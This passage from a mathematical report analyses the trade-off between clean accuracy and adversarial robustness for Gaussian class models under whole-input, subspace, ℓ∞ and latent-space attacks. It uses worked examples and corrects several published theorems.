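$$\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i+\tau}$$

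This factor differs between components with different variances, so the weights change direction. Among linear rules, only positive multiples of the ordinary weights reach the lowest clean error, so any change of direction raises that error. Ordinary training misses the lowest robust error exactly when the direction changes.

This loss of accuracy remains in Kumano's transformers even with unlimited data. The paper also tests the theory on Gaussian data with 100 dimensions, ten of which carry information about the label, and an ℓ2 radius of 0.8. By the formulas above, the best robust rule has 94.3% clean accuracy and 77.8% robust accuracy, while the best clean rule has 99.3% clean accuracy. With 1,000 training tasks and 1,000 examples per prompt, the adversarially trained model averaged 94.0% clean and 77.6% robust accuracy. Nearly all of its shortfall in clean accuracy is therefore unavoidable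 for the best robust rule, rather than a result of imperfect training.

The ordinarily trained model in the same experiment averaged 98.4% clean accuracy and 45.1% robust accuracy, though robust accuracy varied widely between runs. The rule with the highest possible clean accuracy would have a robust accuracy of only 5.4%. The trained model was about one point less accurate than this rule on clean data but far more robust, so near-perfect clean accuracy is a poor guide to robustness in this problem.

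### An example in two dimensions

In this example, $\mu=(1.5,\,0.3)$ and the coordinates are uncorrelated, with variances 1 and 0.04. The standard deviations are 1 and 0.2, so the mean is 1.5 standard deviations from zero on each axis and both axes are equally informative. The first axis is the first principal component within each class. The ordinary weights $\mu_i/\lambda_i$ are (1.5, 7.5). The second weight is five times the first because the noise on the second axis is smaller.

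The second axis is therefore more vulnerable. An attack with radius 0.3 can move an input by 0.3 standard deviations along the first axis or by 1.5 along the second.

For the whole-input attack, solving the equation gives $\tau\approx0.143$ and weights of about (1.31, 1.64). For an attack along the first axis only, $\tau=0.25$ and the weights are (1.2, 7.5). For an attack along the second axis only, the radius equals the mean on that axis, so the best classifier gives that axis zero weight. The errors, in per cent, are as follows.

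| Trained against | Second weight ÷ first | Clean error | First-axis attack | Second-axis attack | Whole-input attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 5 | 1.69 | 2.81 | 14.4 | 14.9 |
| First axis | 6.25 | 1.75 | 2.74 | 17.4 | 17.8 |
| Second axis | 0 | 6.68 | 11.5 | 6.7 | 11.5 |
| Whole input | 1.25 | 3.44 | 6.3 | 7.3 | 8.8 |

Whole-input training doubles the clean error, from 1.7% to 3.4%, and lowers the whole-input robust error from 14.9% to 8.8%. First-axis training lowers clean accuracy by only 0.06 points, partly because the first-axis attack is so weak. The attack raises the ordinary classifier's error by just over one point, and training against it recovers 0.07 points.

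First-axis training also raises the robust error under the whole-input attack from 14.9% to 17.8%. It lowers the weight on the first axis and leaves the second unchanged, so the classifier relies more on the axis where a shift of 0.3 does the most damage. Ordinary training is therefore the better choice for someone unsure where the attacker could move.

The whole-input classifier makes more mistakes under the first-axis attack (6.3%) than the classifier with no adversarial training (2.8%), even though the attacks it was trained against include this one. This can happen because training minimises the error under the worst allowed perturbation, which can increase the error under milder ones.

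Defending the second axis alone lowers clean accuracy by 5.0 points, nearly three times as much as defending the whole input. The attacker has fewer options, but they all lie along the axis that the ordinary classifier depends on most, and the best response is to ignore that axis entirely. Defending against a narrower attack can therefore lower clean accuracy more than defending against a broader one of the same radius.

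The small increase in clean error from first-axis training also depends on the radius. At a radius of 1.0, clean error after first-axis training is 2.9%, and at 1.5 or more it is 6.7%, the same as using the second axis alone. A fixed radius usually covers fewer standard deviations along the leading principal components because their variance is higher. Comparing the two kinds of training at equal radius therefore favours the subspace version on clean accuracy, at least when both directions are similarly informative.

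### Attacks limited coordinate by coordinate

The same reasoning handles ℓ∞ attacks. Mousavi Hosseini and colleagues restate a formula by Dan and colleagues in which the attacker brings the class means as close together as possible, measuring distance relative to the noise, and the classifier is the best clean rule for the shifted means:

$$z^*=\arg\min_{\|z\|_\infty\le1}(\mu-\varepsilon z)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(\mu-\varepsilon z),\qquad w^*=\Sigma^{-1}(\mu-\varepsilon z^*)$$

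If the coordinates are uncorrelated, the attacker reduces the size of every $\mu_i$ by $\varepsilon$, stopping at zero. Statisticians call this soft thresholding. Dobriban and colleagues prove that, for round classes, soft-thresholding the mean gives the best linear rule against an ℓ∞ attack, whether or not the classes are balanced.

In the two-dimensional example, an ℓ∞ attack of radius 0.3 cancels the mean on the second axis, so the best robust rule uses only the first axis. Its clean error is 6.7% and its robust error is 11.5%. At a radius of 0.1, the best robust rule has weights (1.4, 5) and a clean error of 1.82%, which is 0.13 percentage points above the lowest possible clean error.

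Under ℓ∞ attacks, round classes no longer guarantee a cost of zero. If both variances in the example were 1, the radius of 0.3 would still remove the second coordinate and raise the clean error from 6.3% to 6.7%. Mousavi Hosseini and colleagues show that, for balanced classes with uncorrelated coordinates, the cost is zero only if all the non-zero means have the same size, which must be at least $\varepsilon$, whatever the variances. For whole-input ℓ2 attacks, the variances must be equal but the means can be anything. The conditions differ because an ℓ∞ attacker takes the same amount off every mean, which preserves their proportions only if they start out equal, whereas the worst ℓ2 attack takes a fraction $\tau/(\lambda_i+\tau)$ off each, which preserves the proportions only if the variances are equal. Mousavi Hosseini and colleagues regard the symmetry required for ℓ∞ as implausible for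 real data, so they expect some cost in most natural settings.

They also bound its size. For small enough radii and balanced classes, the cost is at most

$$\Phi\!\left(-a+\frac{2C\varepsilon^2}{a}\right)-\Phi(-a),\qquad a=\sqrt{\mu^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu}$$

where $C$ depends only on $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ and is zero when there is no conflict. With uncorrelated coordinates whose means are all at least $\varepsilon$ in size, there is also a lower bound proportional to $\varepsilon^2$. In the example $C=8$, and at a radius of 0.1 the bounds place the cost between 0.05 and 0.34 points, which agrees with the exact 0.13. Halving a small radius thus cuts the cost to about a quarter, and the upper bound also shrinks exponentially as the classes move apart. The paper concludes that robust classifiers with near-perfect accuracy are possible in theory for suitably small radii, and that practical algorithms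 rarely come close.

The restriction to small radii matters a great deal here. One of the theorem's conditions is

$$\varepsilon\le\frac{\mu^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu}{2\sum_i|(\Sigma^{-1}\mu)_i|}$$

The numerator is the ordinary classifier's mean margin, and $\varepsilon$ times the sum is what the attack removes from it. The condition therefore holds only when the attack removes at most half the mean margin, so the ordinary classifier still labels most attacked inputs correctly. The attack that raised the error on handwritten 3s and 7s to 99% is far outside this range, as are most attacks that researchers use to show that ordinary image networks fail. In the two-dimensional example, the condition holds only up to a radius of 0.25, and at 0.3 the accuracy loss is already 5.0 points. The theorem is good evidence that very small radii cause little loss of accuracy, but it doesn't show whether the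 shortfalls seen at the usual radii are avoidable.

### Unequal classes

Even round classes and a whole-input ℓ2 attack involve a cost if one class is more common than the other. Let the positive class have probability $\pi$, let $\Sigma=I$, and write $q=\ln\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}$. Dobriban and colleagues prove that the robust Bayes classifier predicts +1 when

$$\Big(1-\frac{\varepsilon}{\|\mu\|}\Big)x^\top\mu>\frac q2$$

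Setting $\varepsilon=0$ gives the best clean rule. The attacker weakens the evidence in each input but can't change how common the classes are, so the robust rule relies more on the class frequencies and requires stronger evidence to predict the rare class.

In one of their examples, $\|\mu\|=1$, $\pi=0.2$ and $\varepsilon=0.5$. The robust classifier's threshold on $x^\top\mu$ is 1.39, twice the standard classifier's 0.69. The higher threshold lowers the robust error from 20.8% to 18.6% but raises the clean error from 11.2% to 13.7%. All of the extra clean errors are on the rare positive class, where the share of mislabeled inputs rises from 38% to 65%. On the negative class, that share falls from 4.5% to 0.9%. Always predicting −1 has a robust error of 20%, only 1.4 points worse than the robust classifier.

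Dobriban and colleagues show that for any classifier, however flexible, some threshold on $x^\top\mu$ does at least as well on both clean and robust error. The proof combines two classical facts. Among all regions with a given Gaussian probability, half-spaces gain the least probability when expanded by a distance $\varepsilon$, and thresholds on $x^\top\mu$ are the most powerful tests for distinguishing the two classes.

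Class imbalance normally makes classification easier, because a classifier can favor the more common label. Mousavi Hosseini and colleagues found that imbalance does not always reduce the clean error of the robust Bayes classifier, and they give an exact condition for when it fails to. Their theorem is for ℓ∞ attacks, but ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks are identical when there is only one feature. For one feature with mean 1, variance 1 and an attack radius of 0.7, the clean errors are as follows:

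| Share of the rarer class | Best clean rule (%) | Best robust rule (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| 40% | 15.4 | 17.7 |
| 30% | 13.9 | 20.4 |
| 20% | 11.2 | 18.1 |

When the classes are balanced, the two rules are the same. As the imbalance grows, the robust rule's clean error first rises because its threshold moves too far for clean data, then falls because the rare class has fewer inputs to mislabel. If the features are uncorrelated and their means are all the same size, an attack radius above half that size is enough to produce this pattern.

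Adversarial training with the logistic loss finds the right threshold. Suppose a classifier assigns log-odds of $2w^{*\top}x-q$ to the positive class. The worst attack against it is the shift $-y\tau Pw^*$. Its log-odds are correct on data shifted this way, so no other classifier has a lower logistic loss there. The same argument holds for general covariances and for subspace attacks. Dobriban and colleagues state that training the weights and threshold together with a convex loss gives a threshold of zero, even for unequal classes. That can't be right in general, since logistic regression without an attacker already recovers the non-zero threshold. Their proof treats the average label as zero, which is true only for balanced classes.

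With three classes, the best robust rule can change abruptly. Suppose the classes have means −1, 0 and 1 along a line, with variance 1, and the attack radius is 0.3. A natural rule assigns inputs in an interval around zero to the middle class. If the interval is narrower than twice the radius, the attacker can push every input out of it, so the interval gives no robust accuracy on the middle class and lowers it on the other two. The best rule therefore either leaves out the middle class or gives it an interval wider than 0.6.

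When the three classes are equally common, never predicting the middle one lowers the robust error from 56.1% to 49.5% and raises the clean error from 41.1% to 43.9%. A worked example by Dobriban and colleagues gives 0.56 as the lowest robust error in this case, but that is the error when the middle class is kept, and by their theorem the best rule omits it. If the middle class becomes more common while the other two stay equal, the interval assigned to it appears once its share passes about 41.5%, with an initial width of 2.7. Without an attacker, the interval would widen gradually from zero. Dobriban and colleagues prove that these are the best rules among those with two parallel thresholds, and conjecture that no other classifier does better.

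### Bounds for other distributions and attacks

These exact results depend on the Gaussian model. Bahmani (2025), in *A Fundamental Accuracy—Robustness Trade-off in Regression and Classification*, warns against generalising from models in which a simple predictor is close to optimal, and derives a bound that holds for any distribution and any classifier:

$$R_0(f)+R_\varepsilon(f)\;\ge\;\max\Big\{\Pr\big(\text{some allowed }\delta\text{ changes }f(x)\big),\;\Pr(y\neq y')\Big\}$$

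Here $y'$ is a second label drawn independently for the same input, so the second term measures how noisy the labels are. The first term arises because, if a perturbation changes the classifier's prediction, the predictions before and after can't both be correct, so the input adds at least one mistake to the sum of clean and robust error.

The bound also applies to subspace attacks if the allowed perturbations are restricted to the subspace. For the ordinary classifier in the two-dimensional example, the whole-input attack can change the answer on 14.9% of inputs, and the two errors add up to 16.6%. The first-axis attack can change the answer on only 1.8% of inputs. In that case label noise gives the stronger lower bound on the sum of the two errors, 2.6%, and the actual sum is 4.5%.

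The bound shows that an accurate classifier with many inputs near its boundary must have a high robust error. It doesn't measure the loss of clean accuracy, although the paper's title calls this a trade-off. To conclude that robustness reduces accuracy, one also needs to know that some other classifier has a lower robust error, and that every such classifier is less accurate. For example, with balanced round classes, a mean of length 1 and a radius of 0.5, an attack can change the best classifier's answer on 24.2% of inputs, yet that classifier minimises both clean and robust error. Bahmani states the intuition conditionally, saying that the trade-off arises if no nearly optimal predictor is smooth.

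A similar bound holds for squared loss. The sum of the clean and robust losses is at least one sixth of the mean squared change the attacker can cause in the prediction. Bahmani applies this bound to functions that raise a weighted sum of the inputs to the power $p$, and finds that robustness worsens as $p$ grows.

Ideally, a bound for subspace attacks would depend only on the number of directions the attacker controls. *Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (Joshi, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2019) studies attackers who can change only $k$ attributes of a photographed face, such as eyeglasses, age or skin complexion, where $k$ is far smaller than the number of pixels $d$. A generative model turns the chosen attributes back into a natural-looking image. Attacks on a gender classifier became more effective as the researchers added attributes. They support this finding with an upper bound on the classification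 error in a simplified model, where the attack space has dimension $k$ instead of $d$.

For a linear classifier, the number of attacked directions $k$ is a useful guide to the damage when the subspace is chosen at random. The attack removes exactly $\varepsilon\|Pw\|$ from the margin, and the average of $\|Pw\|^2$ over random subspaces is $(k/d)\|w\|^2$. Attacking eight random directions among 784 pixels would therefore remove about a tenth as much as a whole-input attack of the same radius. But face attributes and principal components are not random directions. In the two-dimensional example, both single-axis attacks have $k=1$, but the attack along the first axis removes 0.45 from the ordinary classifier's mean margin of 4.5, while the attack along the second removes 2.25. A guarantee based only on $k$ and the radius would have to allow for a loss of 2.25, which overstates the damage along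 the first axis fivefold.

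## How much loss each kind of attack adds

An attacker has a different goal when the learner fits the class distributions by likelihood instead of fitting a decision boundary. Ilyas and colleagues analysed adversarial training with the likelihood objective in the two-Gaussian model, and Xiao and colleagues extended the analysis to subspace and latent-space attacks. The results below give the loss that an attack adds when the classifier is held fixed.

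### The likelihood model

The learner chooses a mean $\mu$ and a covariance $\Sigma$, and describes the two classes as $N(\mu,\Sigma)$ and $N(-\mu,\Sigma)$. Because the classes are mirror images, one can replace every negative-class input $x$ by $-x$ and work with a single cloud centred at $\mu$. The loss is the negative log-likelihood, which is high when the fitted distribution makes the input look improbable:

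$$\ell(x;\mu,\Sigma)=\tfrac d2\log 2\pi+\tfrac12\log|\Sigma|+\tfrac12(x-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)$$

The determinant $|\Sigma|$ is the product of the eigenvalues of $\Sigma$. The last term is half the squared Mahalanobis distance, which is the number of standard deviations between the input and the centre. With unlimited data and no attacker, the learner recovers the true $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ and labels inputs by the sign of $\mu^\top\Sigma^{-1}x$, which is the most accurate rule on clean inputs. Adversarial training would change the fitted covariance, but here $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are fixed at their true values.

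The attacker can alter only the last term. Suppose the variances are 1 and 0.04, as in the previous section's two-dimensional example, and an input lies one standard deviation from the centre along one axis. If it lies along the first axis, moving it 0.1 further out takes it to 1.1 standard deviations and adds $\frac12(1.1^2-1)=0.105$ to the loss. If it lies along the second, the same step takes it to 1.5 standard deviations and adds 0.625. Ilyas and colleagues describe vulnerability as a mismatch between two ways of measuring distance, since the attacker is limited by ordinary length while the loss depends on Mahalanobis distance.

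### The best perturbation

Let $v=x-\mu$, with $v_i$ its part along the $i$-th eigenvector. Instead of a hard limit on the perturbation's length, it is easier to charge the attacker for length:

$$\max_{\delta}\;\tfrac12(v+\delta)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(v+\delta)-\tfrac L2\|\delta\|_2^2$$

The Lagrange multiplier $L$ is the price, so a high $L$ means a small perturbation. Setting the gradient to zero gives $\Sigma^{-1}(v+\delta)=L\delta$, or, one component at a time,

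$$\delta_i=\frac{v_i}{L\lambda_i-1}$$

This is a maximum only if $L$ is greater than $1/\lambda_i$ for every $i$. If $L$ is smaller, the attacker's gain along the direction in which the data vary least grows faster than the penalty, and the attacker would move the input infinitely far.

The attack therefore multiplies each $v_i$ by $1+1/(L\lambda_i-1)$. The average of $v_i^2$ is $\lambda_i$, which cancels the $\lambda_i$ in the Mahalanobis distance, and the average added loss is

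$$A=\frac12\sum_{i=1}^{d}\left[\Big(1+\frac{1}{L\lambda_i-1}\Big)^2-1\right]$$

A subspace attack along the top $q$ principal components cannot move the other components, so the sum stops at $q$ and $L$ only has to exceed $1/\lambda_q$.

This attack differs from the one that causes the most mistakes, described in the previous section, which shifts the two class means towards each other. This attack leaves the means in place and spreads each class out by moving every input away from its own class mean. An input on the side of its mean farther from the other class therefore usually moves away from the decision boundary and becomes easier to classify.

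The formula also doesn't contain $\mu$, so an attack of the same radius would add just as much loss if the two classes were ten times farther apart, even though it would then cause almost no mistakes.

### From the multiplier to a radius

The price $L$ means little by itself, so it helps to convert it into a length. Ilyas and colleagues fix the average squared length of the perturbation at $\varepsilon^2$, which for a subspace attack gives

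$$\varepsilon^2=\sum_{i=1}^{q}\frac{\lambda_i}{(L\lambda_i-1)^2}$$

with $q=d$ for the whole input. When $\varepsilon$ is small, $L$ is large and the 1 in the denominator hardly matters. Then $L\approx\sqrt{\sum 1/\lambda_i}\,/\,\varepsilon$, and the added loss is

$$A\approx\varepsilon\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{q}\frac1{\lambda_i}}$$

For a single direction, the conversion is exact at any radius. The added loss is $\varepsilon/\sqrt{\lambda}+\varepsilon^2/(2\lambda)$, which gives the 0.105 and 0.625 found above for variances 1 and 0.04. The following table uses the same variances.

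| Average radius | $L$, whole input | Added loss, whole input | Small-radius estimate | First axis only | Second axis only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 534 | 0.052 | 0.051 | 0.010 | 0.051 |
| 0.1 | 75.5 | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.105 | 0.625 |
| 0.3 | 41.7 | 2.64 | 1.53 | 0.345 | 2.625 |

At a radius of 0.1, the whole-input attack adds six times as much loss as the attack along the top component. It lowers the geometric mean likelihood of an input by 47%, compared with 10% for the top-component attack. Nearly all of the extra damage comes from the second axis, which accounts for 98% of the perturbation's average squared length, so an attack confined to that axis would do almost as much damage as the whole-input attack.

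The gap widens with more dimensions. With 100 dimensions and an $i$-th variance of $1/i^2$, a whole-input attack of radius 0.001 adds about 0.58 to the loss, while an attack of the same radius adds 0.30 on the bottom ten components and only 0.02 on the top ten. Xiao and colleagues found the opposite order in ordinarily trained image networks, where attacks along the top components caused more classification mistakes than attacks along the bottom ones. The likelihood model may describe reasonably well where a loss-raising attacker moves, but it doesn't predict which subspace is most dangerous for a neural network.

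Ilyas and colleagues also prove that, for a given total variance and a given price $L$, round classes suffer the least added loss. The same is true at a given average radius. Let $k$ be the total variance, and suppose the attacker lengthens every $v_i$ by the same fraction, $\varepsilon/\sqrt k$. The average squared length is then $\varepsilon^2$ whatever the shape of the cloud, and the added loss is always

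$$d\Big(\frac{\varepsilon}{\sqrt k}+\frac{\varepsilon^2}{2k}\Big)$$

This is the attacker's best option only if the cloud is round. Otherwise, the attacker can do better by moving less along the wide directions and more along the narrow ones.

### Average and fixed radii

When every input has the same penalty on movement, an input twice as far from the centre moves twice as far, and only the average movement is fixed. If every input instead had the same limit of 0.1, the whole-input attack would add about 0.53 to the loss rather than 0.63, and the first-axis attack 0.085 rather than 0.105. The ratio between them would hardly change.

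For classification the difference can matter more, because inputs near the decision boundary are usually far from their class mean. With the means from the previous section, $\pm(1.5,\,0.3)$, the ordinary classifier mislabels 1.7% of clean inputs. The likelihood attack with an average radius of 0.1 raises this to 4.8%, which is more than the 3.9% that the most damaging attack can reach when every perturbation is limited to 0.1. The error under an attack with a given average radius therefore shouldn't be read as the robust error at that radius.

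Ilyas and colleagues defend the average on the grounds that high-dimensional Gaussian vectors hardly vary in length, so the two versions agree as the number of dimensions grows. The argument holds only if the perturbation is spread over many directions. If nearly all of it lies in one or two narrow directions, as in the example, its length varies from input to input however many other dimensions there are.

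The paper's printed theorem needs three small corrections. First, it sets the attacker's penalty to $C$ times the length of the perturbation, where $C$ corresponds to $L$ in this report. The loss grows with the square of the length, so the attacker would always gain by moving farther and the added loss would be infinite. The proof correctly uses the perturbation for a squared penalty, $\frac C2\|\delta\|_2^2$. Second, the theorem omits the factor of ½, so it would give 1.26 instead of 0.63 in the example. Third, the equation linking the multiplier to the radius has $\varepsilon$ where the definition requires $\varepsilon^2$. These corrections don't affect the conclusion about round classes.

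### How fast the loss shrinks

Xiao and colleagues state that, in the subspace case, the added loss is at most of order $q/(\lambda_qL)^2$ and at least of order $1/(\lambda_qL)^2$. The upper bound contradicts their formula. Each term in the formula's sum has the form $(1+a)^2-1=2a+a^2$ with $a=1/(L\lambda_i-1)$. When $L$ is large, the $2a$ dominates, so the sum shrinks like $1/L$, more slowly than the bound's $1/L^2$.

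A single direction with variance 1 shows the difference. At $L=11$ the added loss is 0.105, and at $L=101$ it is 0.01005. Raising $L$ about ninefold has cut the loss about tenfold, whereas a $1/L^2$ law would have cut it more than eightyfold. Their lower bound is true but weaker than it needs to be. A correct pair, valid whenever $\lambda_qL\ge2$, is

$$\frac{1}{\lambda_qL}\;\le\;A\;\le\;\frac{3q}{\lambda_qL}$$

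The power of $L$ matters because $1/L$ is roughly proportional to the radius $\varepsilon$. The added loss is proportional to $\varepsilon$, so halving a small radius halves the loss. The printed rate would make the loss proportional to $\varepsilon^2$, and small attacks would then be nearly harmless.

By contrast, the drop in clean accuracy from adversarial training shrinks like $\varepsilon^2$ for small ℓ∞ attacks, as Mousavi Hosseini and colleagues showed. Ordinary training has already minimised the clean error, so a small change in the weights barely raises it. An attack instead changes the inputs to a fixed classifier, and the loss is not at a minimum with respect to the inputs. A small attack can therefore do noticeable harm to the ordinary classifier even though defending against it would lower clean accuracy very little.

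The paper's theorem on latent-space attacks contains the same slip and a larger one involving a logarithm. These corrections apply to the 2022 version. dblp lists a later journal version as article 111071 in *Pattern Recognition*, volume 159 (2025). Its formulas may differ, so they are worth comparing before citing the theorems.

### Encoding, perturbing and decoding

For the latent-space attack, Xiao and colleagues use a generative model simple enough to solve, probabilistic principal component analysis (probabilistic PCA). It treats each input as a short code $z$ of $q$ numbers, stretched and rotated into the input space, plus noise of equal strength in every direction:

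$$x=Wz+\mu+\text{noise},\qquad z\sim N(0,I),\quad \text{noise}\sim N(0,\sigma^2I)$$

The best fit to the data is $W=U_q(\Lambda_q-\sigma^2I)^{1/2}$, where the columns of $U_q$ are the top $q$ principal components and $\Lambda_q$ is the diagonal matrix of their eigenvalues. The noise variance $\sigma^2$ is the average of the remaining eigenvalues.

The encoder replaces $x$ by its most probable code, whose $i$-th entry is

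$$z_i=\frac{\sqrt{\lambda_i-\sigma^2}}{\lambda_i}\,v_i$$

The attacker adds $\Delta z$ to the code. The decoder then returns the most probable input for the new code, $W(z+\Delta z)+\mu$.

With $\Delta z=0$, decoding multiplies each of the top $q$ components of $v$ by $1-\sigma^2/\lambda_i$ and sets the rest to zero. The decoded inputs therefore have variances

$$\lambda_i'=\frac{(\lambda_i-\sigma^2)^2}{\lambda_i}\quad(i\le q),\qquad \lambda_i'=0\quad(i>q)$$

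In the two-dimensional example with $q=1$, the noise variance is 0.04. An input at (2, 0.5) from the class centred at (1.5, 0.3) becomes (1.98, 0.3).

The decoder puts the second coordinate exactly at the class mean, which it can do only because it is given the label. This makes the input easier to classify. In this example, encoding and decoding alone lower the ordinary classifier's error from 1.7% to 0.09%, and a latent-space attack with a fixed radius of 0.1 raises it to only 0.13%, still below the error on clean inputs.

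### The logarithm that should cancel

The added loss now has two parts, one from the attacker and one from the change that encoding and decoding make:

$$A=\frac12\sum_{i=1}^{q}\left[\Big(1+\frac{\lambda_i-\sigma^2}{(L-1)\lambda_i+\sigma^2}\Big)^2-1\right]\frac{\lambda_i'}{\lambda_i}\;+\;\frac12\left(\sum_{i=1}^{q}\frac{\lambda_i'}{\lambda_i}-d\right)$$

The theorem of Xiao and colleagues has an additional term, half the logarithm of $\prod\lambda_i'/\prod\lambda_i$. It arises because the published proof replaces the $\Sigma$ in the loss term $\frac12\log|\Sigma|$ with the covariance of the decoded data. But $\Sigma$ is a parameter of the classifier and is the same for original and decoded inputs, so $\frac12\log|\Sigma|$ cancels when one loss is subtracted from the other.

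Because of the extra term, the printed formula absurdly implies that a latent-space attack lowers the loss by an infinite amount when $q$ is less than $d$ and the data vary in all $d$ directions. In that case, the decoded data have no variance in the discarded directions, so the first product is zero and its logarithm is minus infinity.

With the term removed, the result is finite but can still be negative, because the attacker can't return the original input. In the example, encoding and decoding lower the average loss by 0.54, and an attack of average latent radius 0.1 adds back 0.10, for a net change of −0.44. The attack doesn't raise the loss above its clean value until the radius reaches about 0.46.

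Xiao and colleagues also consider two variants in which the decoder adds random noise back, one starting from the code of a real input and the other from a freshly drawn code. They give different expressions for the two covariance matrices, but the longer one simplifies to the shorter. Both keep $\lambda_i$ for the top $q$ components and use $\sigma^2$ for the rest. With only one discarded direction, as in the example, both variants reproduce the original distribution exactly. Encoding and decoding then contributes no change of its own, and an attacker who sees the noise in advance adds 0.103, close to the 0.105 of the first-axis attack.

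### Data that fill only $q$ dimensions

The latent-space result becomes much simpler if the data lie exactly in a $q$-dimensional subspace. The discarded eigenvalues and $\sigma^2$ are then zero, decoding returns the original input, and every component contributes the same amount:

$$A=\frac q2\left[\Big(1+\frac1{L-1}\Big)^2-1\right]$$

The inverse of $\Sigma$ and the likelihood here refer to the subspace alone. The bracket equals $(2L-1)/(L-1)^2$, so the expression is of order $q/L$, not $q/L^2$ as Xiao and colleagues state.

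The factor $q$ is also easy to misread, because $L$ itself depends on $q$ when the radius is fixed. The best perturbation is $\Delta z=z/(L-1)$ and the average squared length of $z$ is $q$, so the average latent radius is $\varepsilon=\sqrt q/(L-1)$. Substituting this gives an exact result for every radius:

$$A=\varepsilon\sqrt q+\frac{\varepsilon^2}{2}$$

Quadrupling the number of dimensions therefore doubles the main term. With 100 dimensions and a latent radius of 0.1, the added loss is 1.005. The attack produces this loss by lengthening each component of $v$ by just 1%, which raises the average Mahalanobis term from 50 to about 51. Xiao and colleagues nevertheless describe the excess risk of on-manifold attacks as large.

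The variances no longer appear in the formula because the latent code is measured in standard deviations. A latent step of 0.1 therefore moves the input by 0.1 along a component with variance 1, by 0.02 along one with variance 0.04, and by 1 along one with variance 100. Xiao and colleagues note the difference in scale and use a separate symbol, $L_2$, for the subspace multiplier.

The two attacks can be compared by matching how far they move the input. Suppose the data fill a two-dimensional subspace with variances 1 and 0.04. A latent-space attack of radius 0.1 adds 0.146 to the loss and moves inputs by an average of 0.072. A subspace attack in the same two dimensions that moves inputs equally far adds 0.43, because it can concentrate on the low-variance component of $v$, while the latent-space attack lengthens all components by the same fraction. When both attacks move inputs equally far,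 the latent-space attack never adds more loss than the subspace attack, and the two add the same amount only if all $q$ variances are equal.

For classification, the latent-space attack has an even simpler effect. Suppose the class means lie in the same subspace as the data. Within a latent radius of $\varepsilon$, the attacker can lower a linear classifier's margin by at most $\varepsilon\|W^\top w\|$, which here equals $\varepsilon\sqrt{w^\top\Sigma w}$, or $\varepsilon$ standard deviations of the margin. The robust error is therefore

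$$R_\varepsilon(w)=\Phi\!\left(\varepsilon-\frac{w^\top\mu}{\sqrt{w^\top\Sigma w}}\right)$$

In the example, an attack of radius 0.1 raises the ordinary classifier's error from 1.7% to 2.2%. The increase would be the same for thousand-dimensional data with the same clean error, but the added log-likelihood loss would be over twenty times as large.

The weights that minimise the clean error also minimise this robust error, at any radius. This follows from the result for round classes, because measuring each component in standard deviations makes the classes round. So in this idealised case, defending against latent-space attacks does not reduce clean accuracy, even if defending against whole-input or subspace attacks on the same data would.

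### Why the whole-input loss becomes infinite

If an eigenvalue of $\Sigma$ is zero, the data do not vary in the corresponding direction. Xiao and colleagues point out that the added loss is then infinite under a whole-input attack but finite under attacks along the directions in which the data vary. They conclude that ordinary attacks perturb inputs mainly in off-manifold directions rather than on-manifold ones.

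The added loss grows toward infinity as the variance along the attacked direction shrinks. An attack of radius 0.1 adds 0.625 to the loss when the variance is 0.04. With variance 0.0001, the same step covers ten standard deviations and adds 60, and with variance 0.000001 it adds 5,100. In the limit of zero variance, the fitted Gaussian gives zero density to every point off the surface, so the negative log density there is infinite. No finite penalty $L$ can then limit the attacker, because $L$ would have to exceed the reciprocal of the variance, which is infinite in this limit.

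Classification error is a probability, so it can't grow without bound like this, and it may not rise at all. Suppose the means are $\pm(1.5,\,0)$ and the first variance is 1. The second coordinate carries no information about the label, so the ordinary classifier gives it zero weight however small its variance is. A whole-input attack of radius 0.1 raises the error from 6.7% to 8.1%, and so does an attack of the same radius along the first axis alone. As the second variance approaches zero, the log-likelihood loss added by the whole-input attack goes to infinity, while the error stays at 8.1%.

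If the class means differ along the thin direction, the error depends on how far apart they are. With means $\pm(1.5,\,0.3)$ and a second variance close to zero, the second coordinate separates the classes almost perfectly, and the ordinary classifier relies on it almost entirely. An attack of radius 0.1 moves an input only a third of the way to the boundary and causes almost no mistakes, but an attack of radius just over 0.3 causes almost every input to be misclassified. The added log-likelihood loss is enormous at both radii, so it does not show this difference in error.

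Most image classifiers minimise a loss that depends on the input only through the scores the network gives to the possible labels. A perturbation that doesn't change those scores adds nothing to the loss, even if it moves the image far from the training data. The infinite value is therefore specific to density models and can't by itself explain why adversarially trained networks remain weak against on-manifold attacks.

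*A Manifold View of Adversarial Risk* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) separates the two kinds of direction without using likelihood. It defines one adversarial risk for perturbations perpendicular to the data surface and another for perturbations within it, and uses them to bound the usual adversarial risk from above and below.

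## What the classifier learns from each kind of training

The previous section kept the fitted density fixed while the attacker moved the inputs. In adversarial training, the learner refits $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ to the attacked inputs, and the attacker responds to the new fit. Ilyas and colleagues solved this problem for whole-input attacks, and Xiao and colleagues extended their solution to subspace and latent-space attacks.

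### One perturbation rule for all inputs

In the original min-max problem the attacker solves a separate problem for each input, with a separate multiplier, and the average over inputs has no simple formula. Both papers therefore swap the order of the average and the maximum. The attacker now picks a single matrix $M$, moves every input by $M(x-\mu)$, and has to respect a limit only on average:

$$\min_{\mu,\Sigma}\;\max_{M}\;\mathbb{E}\,\ell\big(x+M(x-\mu);\mu,\Sigma\big)\qquad\text{with}\qquad \mathbb{E}\|M(x-\mu)\|^2=\varepsilon^2$$

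For a subspace attack, $M$ moves inputs only within the subspace. For a latent-space attack, it gives the change in the code. Restricting the attacker to a matrix costs nothing here, because with a common price $L$ the best perturbation was already a fixed multiple of each component of $x-\mu$. (Xiao and colleagues state the problem with a limit on the average length, but their proof limits the average squared length, and the formulas below need the squared version.)

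### Danskin's theorem

The learner has to minimise a maximum over attacks $z$, $f(\theta)=\max_z\phi(\theta,z)$. Danskin's theorem (1967) applies if the attacker's options form a closed and bounded set that does not depend on $\theta$, and $\phi$ is convex and smooth in $\theta$. Differentiating $\phi$ with respect to $\theta$, while holding fixed a worst attack for the current $\theta$, then gives a subgradient of $f$, which generalises the slope to functions with kinks. If this subgradient is zero, $\theta$ is a global minimum.

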